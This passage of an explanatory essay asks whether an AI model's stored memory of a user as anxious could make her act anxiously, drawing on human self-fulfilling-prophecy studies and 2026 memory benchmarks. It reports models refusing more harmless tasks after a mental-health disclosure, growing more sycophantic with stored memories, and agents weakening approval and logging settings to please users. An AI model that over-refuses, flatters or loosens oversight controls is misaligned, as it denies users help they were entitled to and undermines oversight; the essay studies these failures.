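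Women who were certain of how they saw themselves resisted the interviewer's expectation, however certain the interviewer was, and the interviewers eventually changed their minds. When neither side was very certain, the women still acted in line with their own view of themselves. Their behavior reliably confirmed the expectation only when the interviewer was certain and the woman was not.

Behavioral confirmation therefore looks like a fairly special case, at least for traits on which people have a settled opinion of themselves. But being certain about oneself is different from being certain about the topic under discussion. Maya may have no idea what a probation clause should contain and still be quite sure that she is a calm person, so her questions about the clause would not show that she is the kind of person who confirms expectations.

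Resistance also depends on noticing the other person's expectation. Swann and Stephen Read had people who thought of themselves as likable or dislikable talk to someone new. They tried especially hard to draw out reactions that fitted their self-view when they suspected that the other person saw them differently. In 1985, James Hilton and John Darley reported that targets who knew a perceiver expected them to be cold were able to overcome that impression. Maya has not seen the entry, so she might take the soothing tone for the assistant's ordinary manner and have no reason to object.

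Self-verification doesn't always protect people from harmful treatment, because people seek to confirm negative self-views as well as positive ones. In Swann and Read's experiment, the people who considered themselves dislikable got the least favorable reactions when they suspected that the other person liked them. Swann and Brett Pelham similarly found that college students with a low opinion of themselves were as keen to leave a roommate who thought too well of them as confident students were to leave one who thought too badly of them.

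If Maya were steady and sure of it, she would probably contradict an assistant that treated her as fragile, if she noticed. If she already thought of herself as anxious, she might find the same treatment accurate and even comforting. Self-verification and the assistant's expectation would then both encourage her to act anxiously. Swann and Ely's interviews can't show how strong this combined effect would be, because the perceivers' expectations always conflicted with the target's self-view.

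### A task-choice experiment that did not repeat

Research on gender stereotypes also produced a striking early result and a later failure. Skrypnek and Snyder (1982), in *On the self-perpetuating nature of stereotypes about women and men*, had pairs of strangers, a man and a woman, divide up a list of tasks, some stereotypically masculine and some stereotypically feminine. The partners sat apart and signaled their choices with lights. Some of the men believed their partner was a man, some believed she was a woman, and some had no information.

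Women chose more masculine tasks when their male partner believed they were men, and more feminine tasks when he believed they were women. Both groups also differed from women whose partners had no information, a comparison the telephone and noise experiments lacked. At first the man chose before the woman responded, but the difference persisted when the women could choose first.

A partial replication in 2003 used 36 pairs of students. The perceivers were again all men, but half of the targets were now men. Each perceiver read a false profile of his partner, which described either an athletic, assertive and competitive "John" or a shy, gentle and gullible "Karen". To make the choices matter, the researchers told everyone that they would have to do some of the tasks they picked and pose for photographs while doing them.

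The researchers expected the label to work on women but not on men, reasoning that women would accept the higher-status masculine tasks and men would refuse the lower-status feminine ones. But the label didn't work on women either. Women chose stereotypically feminine tasks and men chose masculine ones, whatever their partner believed. If anything, women chose slightly more feminine tasks when their partner thought they were men. When the targets could choose first, the perceivers adjusted to them, so men whose partners were actually women ended up with more masculine tasks than men whose partners were actually men.

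The researchers attributed this to self-verification, since most people are certain of their sex. That may well explain their own results, but it can't explain why the earlier results were different, because the women in 1982 were presumably just as certain and still went along with the label. In the later experiment, experimenters carried paper slips between the rooms, which was slower and may have interrupted the exchange. Attitudes to gendered tasks may also have changed in the two decades between the experiments.

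It was also small, with nine targets in each combination of actual and believed sex, so it would usually miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Its failure is therefore good evidence against a large, dependable effect in this kind of task, but poor evidence against a small one. Together, the two experiments are a reason not to treat the 1982 result as typical.

### Motives, attention and power

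Perceivers can also weaken the effect. In the simulated job interviews described earlier, a negative expectation had a weaker effect when the interviewers wanted an accurate impression. Steven Neuberg had reported a similar result in 1989.

The improvement takes effort, however. In a 2001 experiment, Jeremy Biesanz and colleagues, including Neuberg, gave interviewers who were trying to be accurate something else to think about during the conversation, and the self-fulfilling prophecy came back.

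Power also affects how much behavioral confirmation occurs. In 1994, John Copeland varied which of two people controlled something the other wanted, and found more behavioral confirmation when the perceiver had this control. One likely reason is that people have more to gain by going along with someone whose goodwill they depend on. Teachers and job interviewers have this kind of power, which may be one reason researchers have found self-fulfilling prophecies in classrooms and interviews.

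### How an assistant compares with these perceivers

No published experiment appears to have varied these conditions with an assistant that remembers its users, so the comparisons below are inferences from research on people.

An assistant resembles the teachers who were most open to false information, since it can store a trait after little contact with the user. It also produces the trait itself, so it has no earlier assessment that would lead it to reject the entry. Whether the entry is later corrected depends on the product. A system that keeps revising its memory might correct it as Maya's calmer conversations accumulate, much as a teacher learns what a child can do. A system that inserts the old entry into each new conversation would keep renewing the false expectation.

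A user of that second kind of system would also have the same perceiver for months or years. The classroom studies of fading are less reassuring here, because a pupil's next teacher can form a new impression, while an assistant keeps using the same stored entry about a user who stays with it until someone or something changes that entry.

The entry is also likely to work as a confident expectation. "User is anxious and needs reassurance" doesn't record how sure the assistant was or that the judgment rests on three messages, so a model given only this line can't take either into account. Its position resembles that of the certain interviewer in Swann and Ely's experiment. Some users would meet the other condition, uncertainty about themselves. A person who asks an assistant whether they are overreacting, or whether they are ready for a promotion, may have no firm view of themselves on the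 trait the assistant has stored.

The comparison with interviewers who wanted to be accurate is less clear. Developers build assistants to be helpful, and a helpful reply to an apparently anxious person may differ from a question that tests whether the person is anxious. An instruction to test the stored trait might have the same benefit as an accuracy goal. Limited attention has no exact counterpart in a language model, although a model can't use evidence that is missing from its context.

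The human evidence is a poor match for a personal assistant in terms of power, because Maya's assistant can't fail her, fire her or turn her down for a job. She can ignore its advice, close the conversation or delete the entry without hurting her standing with the employer. She probably also spends far less of her week with it than a child spends with a teacher. These differences suggest a weaker effect than in a classroom. The gap would narrow if a school used an assistant to grade pupils or an employer used one to interview applicants.

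She may still defer to the assistant on subjects it seems to know better than she does, such as employment contracts. That could make her more willing to accept its view of the probation clause, but not necessarily its view of her character.

If the effect of a stored trait were as small as the typical classroom effect, it would be very hard to see in one person's history. Suppose an entry about anxiety made users sound 0.1 standard deviations more worried. About 54% of them would sound more worried than the average user without the entry, instead of 50%. At 0.3 standard deviations, the figure would be about 62%. A company could detect either difference by comparing enough users with and without the entry.

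## Does an assistant treat a user differently once a trait is stored?

There is good evidence that saved text about a user often changes the replies that user gets. Several research teams measured this in 2026 and found that memory tends to make replies less relevant or more agreeable. They mostly tested preferences, beliefs and background facts, so there is much less evidence about what an entry like Maya's does. They also studied only the assistant's side of the exchange, meaning what it stores and how its replies change.

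### How one evening can become a trait

A memory system has to shorten its input. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students at American colleges, who sent about 90 queries each. They then used language models to condense each student's chats into a memory profile, 5,000 tokens at a time. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and 5,000 of them is very roughly 3,700 words.

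A chunk that size could cover a single evening. If it contains only Maya's messages from the night before an exam, it shows a lot of worry and nothing about how she sounds on other days. Even a complete chat history may make people look more worried than they usually are, because they probably turn to an assistant more when something has gone wrong or a decision is due.

Three worried messages before an exam are weak evidence that a user is generally anxious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in five is generally anxious, and that 90% of anxious users and 60% of other users would send such messages the night before an exam. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the chance that Maya is generally anxious from 20% to about 27%. A system that treated each message as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach about 46%, even though all three messages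 were about the same exam. Both figures are below 50%, so Maya is probably not generally anxious, but the stored entry still reads "User is anxious and needs reassurance."

There is little direct evidence on how accurately models infer traits from chats. Jain and colleagues had two models write a paragraph describing each student's personality, and the students tended to rate the descriptions as somewhat or very accurate. The models did worse on political views, where they declined to guess far more often. GPT-4.1 Mini gave a somewhat accurate account for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

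The personality ratings are encouraging but hard to interpret, because people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves (the Barnum effect). A stricter test would mix in descriptions of other students and check whether each student could pick out their own. The ratings also measure agreement with the students' view of themselves, which may differ from how they behave. These models drew on two weeks of chats, whereas Maya's assistant had three messages.

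*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for assistants with memory, describes a failure called "historical label fixation" that closely resembles Maya's case. The assistant treats an early, tentative impression as a stable diagnosis, even though the user's current symptoms are quite different. In the example, a user mentions having had anxiety on record for a couple of years, and the assistant suggests extending their existing coping strategies to some new problems without asking whether those problems are related to anxiety. The example doesn't show how common this failure is.

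### What one sentence about mental health changed

The closest thing to a controlled test of Maya's entry is *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026), which tested eight models as agents that used software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Each model attempted the same 176 harmless tasks with three versions of the prompt: the task alone; the task preceded by a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel; and the task preceded by the same biography with "I have a mental health condition" added at the end. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how well each agent completed each task.

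The table gives the average scores, as percentages of the maximum, for the three models that lost the most.

| Model | No biography | Plain biography | Biography with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2 | 54.6 | 51.4 |

The plain biography accounted for most of the drop in these models: 6.6 of the 10.4 points that GPT-5.2 lost, 8.8 of the 14.9 that Claude Opus 4.5 lost, and 9.6 of the 12.8 that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost. Without the plain biography for comparison, the whole drop would have been attributed to the mental health sentence. Some other models hardly changed. GPT-5 mini, for example, stayed near 75% throughout.

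Adding the mental health sentence to the biography lowered all eight models' average scores, by 0.7 to 6.2 points. Three of these drops were statistically significant when tested alone. But with eight independent comparisons, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold by luck. Yildirim therefore applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons, after which none of the drops remained significant.

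Scores fell for all eight models, by about 3 points on average. This suggests a real effect, but the eight results aren't independent, because the models did the same tasks and had the same judge. A true drop of about 3 points is plausible, but so is one close to zero.

In a follow-up with three of the models, the drops for DeepSeek 3.2 (3.6 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (5.0 points) were significant this time. They were no larger than before, but the correction for multiple comparisons was milder because it covered three models instead of eight.

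In the same follow-up, Yildirim replaced the mental health condition with a chronic health condition or a physical disability. Neither reliably changed the scores on harmless tasks. Only one of the six direct comparisons between the disclosures was significant: DeepSeek 3.2 scored 3.7 points lower with the mental health condition than with the chronic one. The results therefore do not establish that the models single out mental health.

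Refusals probably account for some of the lost points. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the plain one and 46.0% with the mental health sentence, though the last increase wasn't statistically significant after correction either. These rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday requests, because the tasks were harmless counterparts of harmful ones and some may have looked suspicious.

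The cause is unclear. Yildirim suggests that a model might apply stricter safety rules to someone who seems vulnerable, a filter might react to the words "mental health", or the extra text might change how much weight the model gives to the instructions. Yildirim does not claim that stigma explains the results. Whatever the cause, a user whose agent refuses more often gets less done. This matters for behavioral confirmation because, as in the job interviews described earlier, people who get less opportunity tend to look less capable.

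The experiment differs from Maya's case in three important ways. The user disclosed the condition, whereas Maya's assistant inferred a trait. That disclosure appeared in the prompt rather than in a memory system. The scores measured whether the agent finished a task, not whether its tone changed.

### Memories that intrude on unrelated requests

An entry about anxiety would do little harm if the assistant used it only when anxiety was relevant, but models seem to be poor at this. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) paired everyday requests with stored preferences and asked four models whether each preference should determine the answer, contribute to it, or play no part. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to.

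When a stored preference should not have affected the answer, people recognized this 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38% of the time, even though the prompt had told the models to consider whether the preference applied. Three of the four models scored 82% to 96% when the preference should have determined the answer, so their main problem was using stored preferences too readily. When there were several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%.

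Feng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but they tested only four models, too few to establish a trend. Although GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), the smallest model scored lowest.

Over-personalization means using remembered facts where they are irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures it with 1,700 test items built around 20 users. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks for the differences between HTTP and HTTPS. The memory systems returned stored facts even for questions like this, where none were relevant. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references. With memory, it scored between 38.0 and 77.6, depending on the memory system.

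Part of the explanation may be how models process remembered text. Models assign "attention" to each part of their input, which roughly indicates how heavily they draw on it. Hu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, the models gave remembered text more than twice as much attention as the user's question.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a wider range of models. In *PersistBench*, they gave 18 models a list of about ten memories along with a question from a different area of the user's life. They counted a failure if a memory inappropriately affected at least one of three replies. The median failure rate was 53%, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3. Swapping memories between users at random cut the failure rates by a factor of 2 to 12, so the content of the memories mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

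These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into the problem, because the test items came from a search that favored combinations of memories and questions likely to make models fail. Counting an item as failed if any of three replies fails also raises the percentages. If failures were independent, a model that failed on 53% of the items would fail in about 22% of individual replies.

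One common failure was applying the user's attributes to someone else. If Maya asked how to help a friend prepare for an interview, an assistant making this mistake might give advice for a nervous friend because Maya herself is nervous, although she never said the friend was.

### More agreement and softer wording

An assistant might act on the stored trait "needs reassurance" by telling Maya that she has done nothing wrong. Jain and colleagues tested a form of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) that is close to unwarranted reassurance. They adapted ten personal conflicts from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and each story ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

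The table shows how often each model did this without any context, and the estimated percentage-point change when it had a student's full chats or the memory profile made from them.

| Model | Without context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
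| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. Similarly, in OP-Bench, systems that summarize users into profiles or structured records generally over-personalized more than one that only looks up passages of past conversation. This is a bad sign for Maya, because her stored entry records only that she is anxious and leaves out the exam she was worried about in her original messages.

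However, the profiles in Jain and colleagues' experiment came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. Some of the change may also have nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, much as the plain biography lowered task scores in Yildirim's experiment.

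The rise also occurs when actual memory systems select the memories. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the sycophancy items from PersistBench on six models with four memory systems. These items ask for an objective answer while the memory contains the user's beliefs or claims about themselves. On average, the models gave sycophantic answers 19.3% of the time without memory and roughly twice as often with it. The paper's text gives the rate with memory as 37.5% to 44.9%, but its results for individual models average 39.8% to 45.1%. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 2.5% to about 8%.

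Pulipaka and colleagues reported much higher rates on the same items, with a median of about 97% across their models. Gemini 3 Pro, which both teams tested, failed on every item in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment but on only 36% to 44% in Zhang and colleagues'. In the earlier test the model always saw the user's whole list of memories, while in the later one a memory system chose which to include. The scoring may also have differed. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends so much on the setup that neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate in a real product.

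Memory affects wording as well as content. Hu and colleagues found that answers to their sycophancy questions contained more agreeable or deferential words, such as "really", "might" and "especially", when they were written with memory. Answers without memory were more neutral and factual. Someone who reads "this might be a concern" instead of "this is a standard clause" could well feel less sure of the clause, though the researchers did not test this with readers.

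Most of these memories recorded beliefs and interests rather than traits. An assistant that agrees with a user's false belief is repeating the user's own opinion, but an assistant that treats a user gently because it wrongly stored that she is fragile may be acting on an opinion she doesn't share.

In another test, closer to one of stored traits, Zhang and colleagues gave agents memories suggesting, for example, that the user was impatient or preferred minimal effort. They then assigned the agents a professional task with safety settings, such as whether to require approval or keep a log. The agents often changed these settings to suit the user's supposed personality. Averaged across the six models, the failure rate was about 39% without memory and between 61% and 76% with it. But the rate without memory is given as 5.1% in the paper's introduction, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

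### Maya's job offer with and without the entry

The two replies below are invented illustrations, not the output of a real assistant. In both cases Maya has pasted in the offer and asked for a review. This is how an assistant might answer without the stored line:

> The offer looks sound. The letter describes the salary as a proposal, so you could ask for a little more before you accept. The probation clause is standard. For the first three months, either side can end the job with a week's notice.

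And this is how it might answer with "User is anxious and needs reassurance" in its context:

> It's natural to feel nervous before a big decision, and this is a really good offer. The probation clause is very common, though it might look alarming. They could let you go with a week's notice in the first three months, so it may help to think about how you'd manage if that happened. Which part of the offer worries you most?

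| What changes when the entry is present | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| The reply opens with nerves that Maya never mentioned | Irrelevant memories affected replies in OP-Bench and PersistBench |
| "Really", "might" and "may" soften the wording | Hu and colleagues found more words of this kind with memory |
| The advice about salary disappears | Weak: Yildirim found lower scores on harmless tasks, but the added effect of the mental health sentence was uncertain |
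| A rule that applies to both sides becomes something the employer could do to her | None of these experiments measured this |
| The reply ends by asking what worries her | None of these experiments measured this |

There is the least evidence for the changes most likely to produce a worried answer from the user. A user can easily skip a sentence about nerves, but the closing question is leading, like the questions human interviewers asked in the experiments described earlier. It is unclear whether a stored trait makes an assistant ask more leading questions, but this would be easy to study because it requires only the assistant's replies.

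### Testing an anxiety entry by itself

Few published tests seem to vary a label such as "anxious" while keeping everything else the same. The existing experiments also don't closely resemble everyday use. Apart from the students' chats that Jain and colleagues collected, the memories were mostly invented, and most tests examined one reply at a time. Testing single replies may not matter much for the results on irrelevant memories and sycophancy, because failure rates stayed close to the originals when Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations with a simulated user.

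The age of the models is a bigger concern, because developers have since replaced most of them. Models released within months of each other gave very different results, so a current assistant could do much better or worse than any in the tables.

A direct test would give an assistant the same job offers with Maya's entry, with no entry, and with an irrelevant entry of similar length, such as "User is a project coordinator and enjoys films." The irrelevant entry is essential because Yildirim's results show that a harmless biography can change a model's performance. A fourth version could use the entry "User was worried about an exam in May" to test whether the harm comes from remembering the worry or from turning it into a trait.

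People who didn't know which entry the assistant had seen would then check each reply for reassurance, advice about salary, and questions that assume a worry. Suppose 80% of replies written without the entry mention salary negotiation, and 70% of those written with it do. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 290 replies per version, ideally spread over many job offers.

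## How do people respond to being treated as anxious or fragile?

Some people become more anxious or dependent when others treat them that way, and some don't change. Most of the evidence comes from children and their parents, nursing-home residents, and people who read warnings before upsetting material. It concerns how treatment affects behavior, and all of the treatment came from people or institutions rather than from an assistant with a memory.

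People usually respond to anxiety kindly, unlike the hostility in the noise experiment, so the target has less reason to resist.

### Relief now and worry later

Suppose Maya asks whether the probation clause is a bad sign, and the assistant tells her it isn't. She feels better at once, which makes her more likely to ask again the next time she feels unsure. She also never finds out whether she could have settled the question herself or whether the worry would have passed. If this happens often enough, she may find it hard to feel calm about a decision until someone has reassured her.

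Psychologists describe a similar cycle in families. *Parent-Child Agreement on Family Accommodation Differentially Predicts Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Shimshoni and colleagues, 2020) defines family accommodation as changes relatives make to their behavior and routines to help someone with a psychiatric disorder avoid or relieve distress. Parents may repeatedly reassure a worried child, let a frightened child sleep in their bed, or speak for a child who is anxious around strangers. A parent who orders for the child in a restaurant ends the distress immediately, but the child gets no practice at ordering and no evidence that it is safe. In some studies, 95% to 100% of parents of children with anxiety disorders reported accommodating them frequently.

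People with worse symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) tend to have more accommodating families. *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between family accommodation and OCD* (Strauss, Hale and Stobie, 2015) combined 14 studies with 849 participants and found a correlation of 0.35. But worse symptoms also give a family more to accommodate, so the correlation can't show which causes which.

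The link between accommodation and anxiety may also depend on who fills in the questionnaires. In Zilcha-Mano and colleagues' sample of anxious children, mothers' ratings of their own accommodation correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of the child's anxiety, but at only 0.20 with the child's own ratings. A mother who sees her child as very anxious may simply notice more of what she does to help.

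### A trial that treated only the parents

A better test of the theory is to change what the parents do and see what happens to the child. Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two 12-session treatments. In one, the child had cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT), which included gradually facing feared situations. In the other, called SPACE, a therapist met only with the parents.

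SPACE teaches parents to accommodate less while continuing to support the child. According to *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a plan for a later study of SPACE, parents choose one accommodation to change and tell the child about the plan in a letter. They also learn to acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope with it.

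The table combines the trial's abstract with percentages from a press release about the trial, Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020). The evaluators who diagnosed the children didn't know which treatment each family had received.

| | SPACE | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Children assigned | 64 | 60 |
| Who attended the sessions | Parents | The child |
| No longer had any anxiety disorder | About 60% | About 60% |
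| Symptoms improved significantly | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Family accommodation | Fell more | Fell |

Lebowitz and colleagues designed the trial to test whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a margin set in advance, and concluded that it wasn't. The higher improvement rate for SPACE therefore doesn't establish that it works better. About 78% of the children completed all the sessions and assessments, and dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups.

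Therapists never treated the children in the SPACE group, so any effect on them must have come through their parents. This is good evidence that changing how other people respond to an anxious child can reduce the child's anxiety. It is stronger evidence than the correlations because the parents who learned to respond differently were chosen at random.

The trial had no untreated group, though, and some of these children would probably have improved anyway, since families often seek help when a child is at their worst. *A randomised controlled feasibility trial of guided parent-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* cites an earlier trial in which some parents received written materials but no contact with a therapist. After 12 and 24 weeks, around 15% more of their children were free of an anxiety disorder than children on a waiting list. This also suggests that parents can make a difference,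 but the earlier trial didn't test SPACE.

The trial also cannot show that the children improved because their parents accommodated them less. SPACE parents also learned to express acceptance and confidence, and either might have helped by itself. Accommodation fell more with SPACE than with CBT, yet the two groups ended with similar levels of anxiety. If accommodation were the only cause of the children's continuing anxiety, the SPACE group should have improved more. Accommodation could still be one cause among several, since CBT reduces anxiety in other ways.

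The trial's biggest limitation in Maya's case is that every child in it already had an anxiety disorder. Accommodation could help keep an existing disorder going and still be unable to make a calm person anxious. The trial is therefore more relevant to users whose stored trait is at least partly accurate.

### When the anxious person changes the treatment

Parents in the CBT group also accommodated less by the end, although the therapists had deliberately avoided advising them on how to behave. The most likely reason is that their children became less anxious and needed less help. This suggests that children can also influence how their parents treat them.

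In *Testing reciprocal associations between child anxiety and parenting across early interventions*, Novick, Meyer and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes in parents' accommodation predicted later changes in children's anxiety, and vice versa. They randomly assigned the families of 151 very inhibited preschoolers to a program for parents alone or to one that also included group sessions for the children. They found both effects in the program that included children and neither in the parents-only program. This doesn't fit well with a simple account in which the parents' behavior drives the child's anxiety, since one would most expect to see that effect in a program for parents. Novick and colleagues suggested that childhood anxiety may develop through the child's influence on the parents rather than the reverse.

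Zilcha-Mano and colleagues' analysis of 104 families from the SPACE trial gives mixed evidence on whether accommodation falls before anxiety. On the children's ratings, about three-quarters of the drop in accommodation came in the first half of treatment, while their anxiety fell slightly more in the second half, as we would expect if less accommodation led to less anxiety. On the mothers' ratings, both fell mostly in the second half. These averages combine the two treatments, so they are only weak evidence about timing.

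More accommodation didn't always predict more anxiety later, either. When mother and child agreed that there was a moderate amount, the child's later symptoms were worse than when they agreed that there was a lot or a little. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues suggest that families who agree there is a lot get a clear signal to change. This is plausible for families in treatment, where a therapist can act on that signal, but the finding doesn't suggest that a lot of accommodation is harmless outside treatment.

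### Telling parents to expect distress

The human experiment closest to Maya's case found no effect on the target. Creswell, O'Connor and Brewin (2008), in *The Impact of Parents' Expectations on Parenting Behaviour*, gave 52 children aged 7 to 11 ten minutes to work on 15 anagrams, most of them too hard for their age, while a parent sat with them. Beforehand, the researchers told half of the parents that the child was expected to enjoy the challenge, and the other half that the child might struggle and become upset. The parents believed this, and those in the second group expected their children to be about twice as upset (4.6 against 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10).

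Raters who didn't know what the parents had heard then scored videos of each pair.

| Measure | Parent expected enjoyment | Parent expected distress |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's general involvement (0–8) | 3.69 | 4.19 |
| How far the parent leaned in (0–8) | 4.91 | 5.31 |
| Child's negative mood, as raters saw it (0–8) | 3.73 | 3.26 |
| Child's own rating of worry (0–10) | 3.58 | 3.00 |
| Child's own rating of upset (0–10) | 1.46 | 1.23 |

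The parents who expected distress became somewhat more involved, but the evidence for this is thin. The differences in involvement and posture were statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an increase rather than for a change in either direction. These parents' children were, if anything, slightly calmer, but chance could easily explain that.

The expectation seems to have changed how the children were treated without visibly changing the children themselves. One reason may be that the extra involvement was mild, with both groups near the middle of the scale. Some children also said the puzzles hadn't upset them because it was "just an experiment". With 26 children in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a large effect. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would usually take about 175 children per group.

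Stronger treatment did have an effect in a later experiment. Thirlwall and Creswell (2010), in *The impact of maternal control on children's anxious cognitions, behaviours and affect*, trained 24 mothers to help their four- and five-year-olds prepare two short talks. For one talk, the mother took control, giving frequent directions and writing on the child's paper. For the other, she let the child choose the ideas and helped only when asked. Half of the mothers used the controlling style first, and half used it second. The children weren't in treatment for anxiety.

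When their mothers took control, the children predicted that they would do worse and felt less happy about the talk. Children who were already prone to anxiety also looked more anxious while giving it. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the mothers' criticism and negative gestures, which had also increased. But according to *Intergenerational Transmission of Anxious Information Processing Biases*, a review that covers this experiment, the children's ratings of their performance afterwards didn't seem to differ.

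As with the trained job interviewers, the mothers' behavior was enough to produce the effect, whatever they expected of their children. Thirlwall and Creswell also describe an experiment by De Wilde and Rapee (2008), in which 7- to 13-year-olds were more anxious about giving a speech alone if their mothers had been controlling during an earlier practice. But the mothers had also been told to convey how capable the child was, so the children may have been reacting to that message rather than to the control.

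### Help that leaves people less able

Treating someone as fragile often means doing things for them. In 1982, Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer published a controlled experiment in which some nursing-home residents received help with a puzzle and others received only encouragement. The residents who had received help later did worse on the puzzle than those who had only been encouraged.

Two explanations fit this result. Residents who watch someone else place the pieces get less practice, and residents who keep getting help may conclude that the puzzle is beyond them. If Maya's assistant always read her contracts for her, the lack of practice would make her worse at reading them without changing how she sees herself. Concluding that she isn't capable of reading them would be a dispositional attribution, and could affect how she approaches decisions that have nothing to do with contracts.

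The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied how ordinary care might encourage the same dependence. *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980) cites earlier findings that residents became more or less dependent when the consequences of their behavior changed. To see what consequences residents' behavior usually had, the researchers watched 17 staff members and 36 residents during morning care and recorded the order of their actions.

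*On the social ecology of dependence and independence* (1983) reports observations of 40 residents over three 14-day periods, three months apart. The people around them consistently responded with support when residents behaved dependently in caring for themselves, but showed no particular response when residents managed by themselves. A resident who values company therefore has a reason to wait for someone to do up her buttons, since she may get no company if she does them up herself.

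These observations show how staff and others responded to the residents, but not that the residents became more dependent as a result. The residents' behavior stayed highly stable from one occasion to the next, and the pattern was similar for newer and longer-term residents. If dependence built up slowly over years of such care, the longer-term residents should have been more dependent. Residents may adapt soon after they arrive, or the responses may mainly maintain habits they already had.

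The pattern was also similar across levels of health, so it is less likely that staff were only responding to illness. But some help with washing and dressing is necessary, and staff could do harm by withholding it to encourage independence.

An assistant could produce a similar pattern even without a rule that favors dependence. Maya gets a long, warm answer and a follow-up question when she writes "I'm worried about this clause," but when she writes "I've read the contract and I'm happy with it," the conversation ends because the assistant has little to do. Users who enjoy the longer exchange would have a reason to bring the assistant worries. But most people depend less on a chat assistant for company than a nursing-home resident depends on staff, so the incentive should usually be weaker.

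### Warnings raise distress before the material

People who expect someone to be upset often warn them first. Trigger warnings, for example, tell readers or viewers that something may touch on painful past experiences. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 reports on the effects of these warnings. Life in Mind, an Australian mental health and suicide prevention site, summarizes the results. Each effect below is the difference, in standard deviations, between people who did and did not get a warning, with its 95% confidence interval.

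| Outcome | Effect of a warning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distress before the material | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress in response to the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people feel worse while they waited for the material, but made almost no difference to how they felt about it. The effect on distress beforehand was 0.43, which means that about 67% of people who read a warning would be more distressed than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if warnings had no effect. The range is wide, from about 54% to 78%. The estimate for distress afterwards is much more precise, and suggests that warnings have neither a useful benefit nor a serious harm on average.

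The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* reports that the studies also found changes in heart rate, so the increase in anxiety before exposure probably isn't only people saying what they think researchers want to hear. Warnings may also fail to help because they tell people they may become distressed without telling them what to do about it, according to the researchers quoted in SciTechDaily.

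With a chat assistant, the length of the wait after a warning matters a great deal. If the assistant writes that the probation clause "might look alarming" and explains the clause in the next sentence, Maya's anticipation lasts a few seconds. If it suggests that she prepare herself for a difficult conversation with the employer, she may wait days for that conversation. She would write her next messages during that wait, when warnings raise distress, so they could sound anxious even if the conversation turned out to be easy.

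Warnings may have more influence when people can't judge for themselves what they're being warned about. *Managing anxiety-related disorders from pregnancy to parenthood*, a review for clinicians, describes a meta-analysis of 17 experiments with children aged 30 months to 18 years. When parents described something unfamiliar as threatening, the children reacted to it with more fear, and the effect was large at every age. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Material with a trigger warning is usually distressing even without the warning, whereas a child has few other clues about an unfamiliar object. Maya's clause is harmless but unfamiliar, so it is more like the unfamiliar object, although she is an adult and can look it up.

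### The case for supportive treatment

It is possible to give less reassurance without being cold. The treatment in the SPACE trial was built around reducing reassurance, but it still taught parents to accept that an anxious child's fear was real and to validate it, which means telling the child that the feeling makes sense. A parent who says "I know this is scary, and I think you can do it" supports the child, while one who says "I'll call them for you" removes the task. Maya's assistant could likewise support her or take over the task.

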